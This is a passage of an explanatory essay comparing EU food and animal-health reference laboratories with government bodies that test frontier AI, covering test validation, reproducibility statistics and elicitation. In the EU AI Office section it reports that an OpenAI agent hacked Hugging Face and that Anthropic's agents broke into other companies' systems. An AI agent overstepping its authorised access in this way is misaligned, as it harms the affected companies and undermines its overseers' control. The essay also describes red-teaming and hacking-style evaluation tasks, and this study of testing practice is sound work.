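# Public Reference Laboratories for Testing Frontier AI Systems

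## What a reference laboratory is, and who tests frontier AI for governments

A reference laboratory is a laboratory that a public authority puts in charge of testing in one field, such as avian influenza, salmonella or pesticide residues. It sets the test methods, sends other laboratories samples whose correct results it already knows, checks whether they get those results, and confirms difficult findings. Most of its work concerns other laboratories, and the public rarely hears of it. Ministries rely on test results when they close a farm or refuse a shipment of poultry, and reference laboratories are a large part of why a result from Lisbon means the same as one from Tallinn.

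Since 2023, several governments have set up bodies that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. They try to measure, for instance, how much a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. No laboratory is responsible for ensuring that tests in London and Washington would give consistent results. Could a public body do this for AI, as reference laboratories do for food and animal disease?

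### Three tiers of laboratory

The European Union's version of the model is worth studying because the law spells it out. *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), often called the Official Controls Regulation, governs the checks that public authorities carry out on food, feed, animal health and plant pests. It provides for three tiers of laboratory.

Official laboratories do most of the testing. National authorities designate them to examine the samples that inspectors bring in. National reference laboratories sit above them. Each member state must designate at least one for every EU reference laboratory. It may choose a laboratory in another member state, and one laboratory can serve several countries, so a small state doesn't have to build a specialist laboratory for every pathogen.

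The EU reference laboratories are at the top, and each covers its own field. The European Commission, the EU's executive, creates one when the effectiveness of controls depends on the quality, uniformity and reliability of the official laboratories' methods and results, and when there is a recognised need for uniform practice. This means there must be several laboratories and it must matter that they agree, so a dangerous product alone is not enough.

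The Commission chooses each EU reference laboratory through a public selection, either for a term of at least five years or subject to regular review. A candidate must be accredited, meaning that an outside body has formally confirmed its competence, and must have no conflicts of interest. It also needs trained staff and equipment for emergencies and, where relevant, for biosecurity. The Commission can later inspect the laboratory and, after hearing its comments, withdraw the designation.

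Article 94 covers the duties of an EU reference laboratory, so far as its work programme includes them. In plain words, it has to:

- give national reference laboratories guidance on test methods, including reference methods;
- supply them with reference materials, which are stable samples with a known property;
- organise tests in which different laboratories examine the same samples, follow up the results, and report them to the Commission and the member states;
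- coordinate the practical side of bringing in new methods, and pass on news of research;
- train staff from national reference laboratories and, if needed, from official laboratories and countries outside the EU;
- give the Commission scientific help, and work with foreign laboratories and the EU agencies for food safety, medicines and disease control;
- help to diagnose outbreaks by confirming results and characterising the pathogen;
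- check the quality of reagents, the preparations on which diagnostic tests depend;
- keep reference strains and collections, with lists of reference substances and their suppliers;
- develop better methods together with other EU reference laboratories.

Under Article 101, national reference laboratories do much the same work within their own countries. They attend the EU laboratory's courses and take part in its comparative tests. They coordinate the methods of their country's official laboratories, train staff, validate reagents and, where appropriate, organise comparative tests and report the results to the authorities. They also pass on information from the EU laboratory, help the authorities with national control plans, and confirm diagnoses in outbreaks and when a consignment fails a check. Neither article gives a reference laboratory any power over a farmer or a food company.

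### One sample, from the farm to the top

Suppose turkeys start dying in a shed in northern Germany. The farmer's vet suspects avian influenza and notifies the authorities. An official vet stops movements on and off the farm, swabs the throats and cloacas of sick birds, and sends the swabs to the regional veterinary laboratory, which is an official laboratory. There a technician runs a PCR test, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until an instrument can detect it. The first run tests for a gene that all influenza A viruses share. If it is positive, further runs test for H5 and H7, the two subtypes known to turn into the highly pathogenic form in poultry.

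A positive H5 sample goes to the national reference laboratory, the Friedrich-Loeffler-Institut on the Baltic island of Riems. Its staff repeat the test and determine how dangerous the virus is to poultry. They read the genetic sequence for the cleavage site, the spot on the virus's surface protein that an enzyme in the bird must cut before the virus can infect cells. If that spot contains several basic amino acids, enzymes throughout the body can make the cut, and the virus counts as highly pathogenic.

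In an older test, laboratory staff inject the virus into ten six-week-old chickens and score each bird once a day for ten days, from 0 for healthy to 3 for dead. The average of those 100 scores is the pathogenicity index. The laboratories in Padua and Riems both classify a virus as highly pathogenic if its index is above 1.2.

After the confirmation, the veterinary authority, not the laboratory, orders the cull and sets a protection zone of at least three kilometres around the farm, inside a surveillance zone of at least ten. Meanwhile, virus samples or gene sequences go to the EU reference laboratory for avian influenza, at the Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale delle Venezie near Padua, which can take on results that a national laboratory cannot settle. Because it receives strains from across the Union, it is well placed to notice when the virus has mutated so much that the standard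 PCR test has begun to miss it.

The World Organisation for Animal Health, an intergovernmental body in Paris with more than 180 members, also designates reference laboratories around the world, each with a designated expert on a particular disease. The Padua laboratory is one of them. A country without the necessary equipment can send its samples to these laboratories. They also send reference reagents across borders, run comparative tests between countries, and contribute to the organisation's manual of diagnostic tests. The manual matters a great deal for trade, because an importer who distrusts a test has little reason to accept an exporter's claim to be free of the disease.

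### Neighbours of the reference laboratory

In the turkey case, the veterinary authority is the regulator. It can order a cull based on a test result that it could not have produced itself. The regional laboratory is a routine testing laboratory, and its client wants an answer about these particular birds. The case does not involve a certifier. Unlike a reference laboratory, a certifier attests that a product, process or company meets some standard, as with an organic label.

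The metrology institute is perhaps the easiest to mistake for a reference laboratory. It maintains a country's standards for mass, time or amount of substance and calibrates instruments against them, whatever those instruments are used to measure. In the United States this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A reference laboratory specializes in one disease or one family of residues, in the kinds of sample that inspectors encounter, and much of its authority comes from having seen so many of them.

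### What an AI evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might have 200 chemistry questions with four possible answers each. A program sends each question to the model and checks the model's answer against a key. If the model gets 164 right, it scores 82%, while blind guessing would score about 25%.

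A score of 82% on 200 questions has a sampling error. If the questions are a random draw from all those the examiners could have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 200, or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 77% to 87%, so a rival model that scores 85% may be no better. These figures don't establish whether anyone could do something dangerous with the answers.

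Multiple-choice tests are easy to mark but give limited information about a model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes adding open-ended questions. A second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by subject experts, and the institute calibrates this grader using scores from human experts.

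An agent task tests what a model can do when it acts over many steps. The institute heavily uses a format called Capture the Flag. Evaluators set up a target computer system with a weakness and hide a "flag" there, typically a short string of characters. They connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model might issue a command to list the programs running on the target. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This repeats until the model submits the flag or runs out of time. Scoring is automatic because the submitted string either matches the flag or doesn't. Evaluators can repeat the task and report, for example, that the model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

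A swab has nothing like a model's scaffold, the tools and instructions the model is given for a test. With a better scaffold, the same model may solve a task it previously failed. Evaluators therefore work on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping or tuning a model so that the test shows what it can do. How far to take this is a matter of judgement, and the institute's staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to have found the limit of a model's abilities.

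Two other methods rely more on people. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities or ways around its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search. Both methods are slow. The institute planned to work in tiers, with automated tests within a few days, a fuller round with manual work in one to two weeks, and full red teaming over several weeks if the earlier rounds raised concerns. Its staff judged the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

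### The state testing bodies

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that by mid-2026 had set up AI safety institutes or similar organisations that test AI models. These organisations differ most in how they get access to models.

The UK's institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers, under which it has tested several models before release. It is one of the best-funded national institutes. It also wrote Inspect, a free software framework that outside testers can use to run evaluations.

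The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when a provider's written answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations and appoint independent experts to do the testing. Article 84 separately provides for EU testing support structures, the closest thing in the Act to a reference laboratory.

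The evaluation unit that does this work is small, as Stan (2026) reported in late July in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then it was public that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan places the hack only days before the new powers took effect. Anthropic's agents also turned out to have broken into other companies' systems. At a press briefing on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

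It is disputed whether the law covers these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that some lawyers argue an exemption for research covers a company's own testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. The only steps reported so far are letters and replies. The Commission has strong powers to obtain a model but has not yet published a test result obtained by using them.

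The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its NIST page. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, so the new name does not limit the centre to future systems. Its duties include unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and represents US interests against foreign regulation, an unusual task for a measurement body.

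The centre depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. They set up a framework for the centre to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and that the centre had by then renegotiated the older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

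No statute created the centre. A bill to put it into law cleared the House science committee in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later the centre's director resigned after three months in office, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a November Associated Press story on ABC News, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. By then the centre still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research on models, and was informally reporting to a White House office. It still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for uplift studies.

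A second American channel largely bypasses the centre. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). It calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which of them count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The British institute's most thorough tier of testing takes several weeks, which could use up most of that window. Under the order, these provisions expressly may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

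This arrangement may not be entirely voluntary in practice. Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. These events show that the government can delay a release. More important for the comparison with laboratories, Conner's account does not tie any of the decisions to a test result that an outsider could examine.

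The administration finalised its framework for these tests in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would seriously hinder any international scheme, because laboratories cannot check one another's results on a model that only one of them may hold.

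The remaining bodies are mostly offshoots of existing institutions. Singapore's institute is at Nanyang Technological University, Japan's is inside a government agency for information technology, and Korea's is at a state electronics research institute. Canada runs its institute, which shares the initials CAISI with the American centre, through a federal ministry together with research organisations. France linked existing organisations, including its cybersecurity agency and its national metrology laboratory. None of the five began with its own power to compel a developer to hand over a model. They can test systems that developers agree to show them and those that anyone can download or buy. Korea and Singapore have already tested AI agents together.

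Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US now share what they learn about this work through an international network founded in November 2024. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of testing. The UK coordinates the Network in 2026.

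The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agree evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. There was still no consensus on how flexible a report template should be after discussions with industry in San Diego in late 2025. The Network is a forum for agreeing on good practice, and no institution in it plays the role that the Padua laboratory does.

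### The question in parts

Set against the institutions of food control, the AI bodies are scattered. The EU AI Office is a regulator. The American centre lives inside a metrology institute, and the British one tests models much as an official laboratory tests samples, while doing research on the methods as it goes. So it makes little sense to ask whether any of them "is" a reference laboratory. The model is a bundle of functions, and some may carry over to AI while others fail:

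- Can one body write down a test procedure, with a known error, that other evaluators can follow and get the same result?
- Is there any AI model whose relevant ability is known well enough, and stays fixed for long enough, to serve as a reference material?
- Can several evaluators test the same model and learn from the differences which of them made a mistake?
- Can an outside body confirm that an evaluator is competent, when the tests change every few months?
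- When two evaluators disagree about a model, can a third obtain the same model and settle the matter?
- Can the testers stay independent of developers who supply the models, and of governments that want a particular answer?
- Can they keep a dangerous test inside the laboratory?

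## Validated methods

Before a reference laboratory can ask other laboratories to follow a test method, it has to validate the method. This means showing by experiment that the method is fit for a stated purpose and establishing how large its errors are.

Whether a test is fit for use depends on its purpose as much as its error rates. Suppose a blood test for a poultry disease detects 98% of infected birds and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. In a shed of 1,000 birds, half of them infected, it gives 490 correct positives and 5 false ones, so a vet can act on a positive result. If a ministry uses the same test to screen 10,000 birds in a region where one in a thousand has the disease, it finds all or nearly all of the 10 infected birds but also flags about 100 healthy ones, so roughly ten of every eleven positives are false. The test is therefore fit for confirming an outbreak, but it is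 fit for screening only if a second test follows.

### What a validation measures

Trueness is how close the average of many results comes to the accepted value. If a method extracts only half of the pesticide from a lettuce, its trueness is poor, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the fault. Chemists test for this fault by adding a known amount of pesticide to clean lettuce and measuring how much the method recovers.

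Results also scatter around their own average. Repeatability describes the scatter when one laboratory retests the same sample within a short time, using the same method, operator and instrument. Reproducibility describes the scatter when different laboratories apply the same method to the same sample. This scatter is nearly always larger, because staff, equipment and habits differ between laboratories.

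The detection limit is the smallest amount that a method can reliably distinguish from zero. One common rule sets the limit at the average reading from blank samples plus three times their standard deviation. For a PCR test, laboratory staff dilute a sample of known strength step by step to find the lowest concentration that still tests positive in 95% of runs. Without a detection limit, "not found" could mean that the virus was absent or that the test was too weak to find it.

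Two further measures concern animals rather than samples. Diagnostic sensitivity is the share of infected animals that test positive, and diagnostic specificity is the share of uninfected animals that test negative. A PCR test that can detect very small amounts of virus will still miss an infected bird if the virus is in the gut and the vet swabbed the throat. These measures are expensive to estimate. To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within three percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a laboratory needs about 200 animals known to be infected.

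### How a collaborative trial works

Laboratories measure reproducibility in a collaborative trial. The organiser sends portions of one uniform material to several laboratories, which all follow the same written method and test the material at least twice. ISO 5725, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the statistics. It treats each result as the sum of an overall average, a bias specific to the laboratory, and a random error that changes with every measurement.

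Here is a made-up trial in which four laboratories each measure a pesticide in apple purée twice, in milligrams per kilogram:

| Laboratory | First result | Second result | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The first step is to calculate the scatter within laboratories. The variance of a pair of results is half the squared difference between them. The variances here are 0.0008, 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.0002, which average 0.0009. The square root of that average, 0.03, is the repeatability standard deviation.

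The four laboratory means have a variance of 0.0096. Each mean averages two results, so random error contributes half of the within-laboratory variance to this figure, or 0.0009 / 2 = 0.00045. Subtracting that leaves a between-laboratory variance of 0.00915. Adding the full within-laboratory variance gives a reproducibility variance of 0.00915 + 0.0009 = 0.01005, so the reproducibility standard deviation is about 0.10.

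About 91% of the variance lies between laboratories. Laboratory B's two results agree as closely as A's, and B's staff could not tell from their own records that they read 12% above the average. ISO 5725 multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8 to get a limit that the difference between two single results should exceed only about one time in twenty. In this trial, the limit is 0.08 within one laboratory and 0.28 between laboratories. If an exporter's laboratory reports 0.9 and the importer's reports 1.1, the difference is within the limit, and neither has grounds to accuse the other of a mistake.

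Four laboratories are far too few for a real trial. Food chemists usually want valid results from at least eight laboratories, on several materials at different concentrations.

### The Horwitz relation

How good should reproducibility be? William Horwitz, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration, looked through the results of a great many collaborative trials and in 1980 described a surprisingly simple pattern. The scatter between laboratories depended mainly on how dilute the substance was, and hardly at all on what the substance was or which technique the laboratories used. The relation is:

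RSD(%) = 2^(1 − 0.5 log10 C)

RSD, the relative standard deviation between laboratories, is the reproducibility standard deviation as a percentage of the average result. C is the concentration as a mass fraction, so a pure substance has C = 1. At one part per million, C is 10^−6 and its logarithm is −6, so the exponent is 1 + 3 = 4 and the RSD is 2^4, or 16%. The RSD doubles with each hundredfold dilution.

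The apple purée contained about one part per million of the analyte, and the four laboratories' results had a relative standard deviation (RSD) of 10%. Chemists divide the observed RSD by the predicted RSD, which was 16% here, giving a ratio of about 0.6. They generally accept a ratio between 0.5 and 2. A higher ratio suggests that the method is poor or its instructions are unclear. A ratio well below 0.5 can also be suspicious, since the participants may have discussed their results with each other.

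The formula fails for very dilute substances. It gives 45% at one part per billion and 128% at one part per trillion, which would make measurement almost pointless, but laboratories do better than that. Michael Thompson, a British analytical chemist, therefore proposed a constant 22% for concentrations below about 120 parts per billion. Many organisers of laboratory comparisons use this version.

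The relation has no deep theoretical basis, but it is useful because it draws on decades of trials, and a reviewer can compare any new method with them. AI evaluators have no similar record, so nobody can say whether a given difference between two institutes' scores is normal.

### From the bench to a control programme

The World Organisation for Animal Health divides the validation of a diagnostic test into four stages. Developers must first state the test's purpose, such as confirming a clinical case, certifying an animal for trade or showing that a population is free of infection.

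In the first stage, developers work at the bench to measure the test's repeatability, find its detection limit and check that related organisms do not cause a positive result. In the second stage, they run the test on animals whose infection status they know by other means. They use the results to estimate diagnostic sensitivity and specificity and to choose the cut-off between positive and negative. If no perfect comparison test exists, statistical models can estimate the error rates of several imperfect tests together.

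In the third stage, at least three laboratories check reproducibility by running the identical test on the same panel of at least 20 samples, without knowing which are positive. In the fourth, authorities bring the test into routine use, learn how to interpret its results in real populations, and continue to monitor its performance. The organisation also allows provisional recognition based on preliminary estimates, because well-characterised animals are often hard to find.

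Article 34 of the EU's Official Controls Regulation ranks the methods that official laboratories may use. Laboratories must follow any EU rules that set a method or its required performance. If there are none, they can use a method that meets internationally recognised rules or protocols, or a validated method that an EU reference laboratory has developed or recommended. If neither is available, they can use a method that meets national rules or, where no such rules exist, a validated method from a national reference laboratory. At this level, they can also use a method validated in a study between laboratories or within one. In an emergency, if none of these methods exists, the national reference laboratory may use another method until a suitable one has been validated.

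### Guidance for testing language models

AI has nothing yet at the top levels of that hierarchy. The closest candidates are an American draft, a guidance document from the Network and a planned ISO specification.

The American draft is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks. NIST announced it on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices for developers, buyers and outside evaluators. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked readers which practices were established and which were still emerging. Comments closed on 31 March, and in July the Network was still linking to the January draft.

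A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST illustrated it with 22 models on three benchmarks, using a regression that estimates both how hard each question is and how good each model is. In many cases this quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. The regression also splits the variance into its sources, as a collaborative trial does, but a collaborative trial includes the laboratory as an additional source.

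The Network completed its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it builds on the American draft. The members' earlier consensus also reflected many of the American centre's own efforts, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

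Evaluators who follow the Network's guidance first write down why they are testing and exactly what ability they mean to measure. They justify their choice of benchmark and check any automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to measure a model's best performance.

The rules on tuning are the most specific. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises, and then reports that score, has fitted the prompts to those particular questions. To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the questions into separate sets, with two to five for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that stay unseen until the final run. The split makes the final score less precise. A 200-question benchmark would leave about 50 questions for the final run, and if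 the model gets 82% of them right, the standard error is 5.4 percentage points, twice what it would be on all 200. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and the loss of precision matters less with a large benchmark.

Evaluators should keep full logs that record the model version, the provider that served the model, the exact code version and all settings. They should run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognized that it was being tested. To catch a model that is running in a degraded form, they compare early results with published scores. A food laboratory would use a certified sample for this check, but the published scores may come from the developer of the model being tested.

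All this is sensible laboratory discipline, but the scope is narrow. The Network leaves out:

- tests of agents;
- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave;
- human uplift studies;
- assessments that need domain experts to judge professional-level work;
- open-world evaluations, a new field that it leaves to other publications;
- the design of new evaluations;
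- the interpretation of results.

These omissions cover much of what governments most want to know. Agent tasks are the main way to measure hacking ability, and uplift studies come closest to showing whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Leaving out interpretation matters just as much, because an evaluator could follow all of the Network's guidance and still not know whether a result of 82% is alarming. A veterinary test, by contrast, comes with a cut-off, and its validation includes the evidence for that cut-off.

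Some of the gaps may close. The members will give particular attention to agents in their next documents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The American centre now has a draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, which NIST opened for comment in November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The third candidate, ISO/IEC 42119-8, would cover two of the missing subjects. According to ISO's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, it will address red-teaming and the interpretation of results, and will contain requirements as well as guidance. It applies to systems that take text and return text, so it largely leaves out agents' tools and long tasks. In April, IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*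 (2026) described it as the first international standard for testing generative AI, meant to make results more reproducible and comparable. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks and is contributing to the text, says the standard addresses what makes a benchmark useful.

That standard does not exist yet. The project began in September 2025, according to the German standards body DIN, and in mid-2026 it was still an approved work item with a working-group draft. It is due to become a Technical Specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or members are not ready to agree on a full standard.

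European regulators already expect some of the qualities that validation would demonstrate. The Network points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer can hardly show reproducibility with a single in-house run.

### What published results leave out

A collaborative trial needs a written method that a stranger can follow. Published AI results rarely come with one.

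In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models and checked which details came with them. Of the 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 4,975 (98%) lacked at least one of two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum output length. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each next word. The maximum output length matters because a model that runs out of room before it states its answer gets no credit.

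Across all the benchmarks, 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting. The researchers also checked the agent benchmark entries for the evaluation plan and its limits, such as a cap on the number of steps, but no entry included either. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, outsiders supplied about 17% of the basic settings on average and developers supplied none.

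These figures describe only the public record. Some evaluators may have kept the settings in their own files, and some newer models do not let users choose a temperature. But a second laboratory can only work with the information it receives.

It is harder to tell how much the missing details distort the scores. Reuel and colleagues found that only 1.8% of model-benchmark combinations had results from more than one organisation. Of 181 groups of scores from different organisations, 94 showed a gap above the researchers' 5% threshold. In one case, two organisations gave Llama 3.2 scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, but the model comes in several sizes and they may have tested different ones. Some of the other gaps may not be real either, because the software that matched benchmark names was right in only 77% of a checked sample.

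*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner case, in which evaluators had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for one model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. The difference came from the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the sampling error of either score is only about 0.4 points. Repeating the runs would not have closed the 15-point gap. The two teams were in the same position as laboratories B and C in the apple purée trial, on a larger scale.

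Batzner and colleagues found 31 different formats in use for reporting test results, so they created a common one. It records who ran a test, on which model, with what settings and how they scored it. When two results conflict, the database keeps both and shows how they differ. A future reference laboratory would want similar records, but it would also have to decide which harness evaluators should use.

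AI evaluators can share a method more completely than chemists can, because the code, tools and test environment fit into a single file, called a container image. A chemist's method also depends on the skill of the staff and the quirks of the instrument, which can't be sent to a colleague. Few evaluators seem to share such images. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers for how fully they described their evaluations. The eight on agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for the four on older question-and-answer tests, and none of the eight fully identified a container image. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the averages are rough.

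Even an exact copy of the test would not hold the model constant. Many models run on a company's servers, and the Network warns that their output can vary even at a temperature of zero and that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Developers also withdraw old versions. Some methods should not circulate freely. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's aims and methods but would withhold sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. Laboratories would then have to exchange the complete method in confidence, much as they already handle dangerous pathogens.

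### The five per cent rule

Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations for the British institute's Inspect software, has the clearest working rule for agreement between AI tests. Volunteers take a benchmark from a published paper, rewrite it for Inspect, run a leading model on part of it, and compare the score with the original. If the two scores differ by more than 5%, someone has to investigate (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025, *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*). Differences this large are fairly common, usually because the original paper left out details such as the temperature setting.

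Laboratories would call this verification. It shows that a new user can get the original result, which may itself be wrong. The 5% is a round number, whereas in food testing the permitted difference comes from an experiment, as the 0.28 did in the apple purée trial.

The cost of testing makes the rule harder to apply. Contributors often run only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will buy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a published score of 80%, and a volunteer tests a random 100. The standard error is about four percentage points. If the tolerance means five points either way, a flawless copy would fail about one time in five, and a copy with a modest error could easily pass. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that such subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases. The rule is still useful because applying it has exposed many gaps in published methods, but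 a regulator could not use it to settle a dispute.

### Which stages AI tests have passed

The animal-health pathway is a fairly strict way to judge these methods, and it starts with their purpose. According to UK AISI, France's institute tells evaluators to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. This is sound advice. A general benchmark score published for anyone interested doesn't meet that standard.

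Some automated benchmarks have passed much of the first stage. There are reasonable, easy ways to measure their repeatability. Abbas and colleagues, for instance, put each of 100 questions to a model ten times, then choose the number of repeats so that the remaining random variation is small compared with the differences between questions. Evaluators also look for the AI equivalent of a cross-reaction, in which a model scores well for the wrong reason, perhaps because it found the answers online.

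Capability tests are weakest on their detection limit, the most ability a model could have and still fail. No one can yet state this limit, because a better scaffold can turn a failure into a success. A negative result on a dangerous capability is therefore much weaker evidence than a negative PCR test.

No test of dangerous capabilities appears to have passed the second stage. Diagnostic sensitivity would be the share of dangerous models that the test flags, so evaluators need models they already know to be dangerous to estimate it. They have no counterpart to the 200 infected animals in the earlier example, because there may be only a handful of such models, and the most direct proof that a model can help a novice make a pathogen is an experiment that nobody should run. Uplift studies on harmless stand-in tasks could partly answer the question for a few models, but they would be expensive.

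Evaluators could already attempt the third stage. Three institutes could agree on one written protocol and run it on the same 20 open-weight models. An intermediary could hide the models' names, although the institutes will be able to identify some models by asking them. The institutes could then calculate repeatability and reproducibility exactly as in the apple purée trial. Members of the Network have run joint tests, but no AI evaluation seems to have a published reproducibility figure from a trial of this kind. Such a figure would help a minister judge whether a difference between the British and American results is larger than the normal variation between laboratories, though it would not show that the test measures danger.

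The one serious objection is that a validation may not hold for new AI models. A validation covers only the materials in the trial, so a laboratory that has validated a method on apples must check it again before using it on fish. A new AI model may differ enough from its predecessors to require the same check. If so, trials would have to be quick and frequent, with new models each time, and the figures would need an expiry date.

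Governments have skipped to the fourth stage and begun using the tests, because waiting would have meant not testing at all. Article 34 also allows the use of unvalidated methods in an emergency, but only until someone has validated a proper one.

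## Standard conditions or best performance

In the apple purée trial, all four laboratories followed the same written instructions. Otherwise, nobody could have told whether laboratory B's high readings came from the laboratory or from a different method. Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities have a good reason to test models under different conditions. They want to know the most that each model can do, and one model may need different prompts, better tools or more time than another to show it.

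The argument against a fixed protocol runs like this:

1. A decision about risk needs an upper bound on what a model can do.
2. The bound that a test finds depends on elicitation.
3. The best elicitation differs from model to model and improves with time.
4. So a protocol that fixes the conditions can understate the risk, and by more for some models than for others.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the evidence for them, though strong for hacking, is much weaker for some other subjects.

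### Whose upper bound?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI largely accepts the first premise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matched to the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model.

Because testing effort should match the attacker of concern, there is no single upper bound. For an inexperienced attacker, staff at the AI Security Institute suggest prompts that imitate such a person's limited experience. For a foreign intelligence service, evaluators should spend heavily and tune the system extensively. Some decisions don't require an upper bound. A ministry buying a chatbot for its help desk, for example, wants to know how the product performs in ordinary use.

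### How far the budget moves a score

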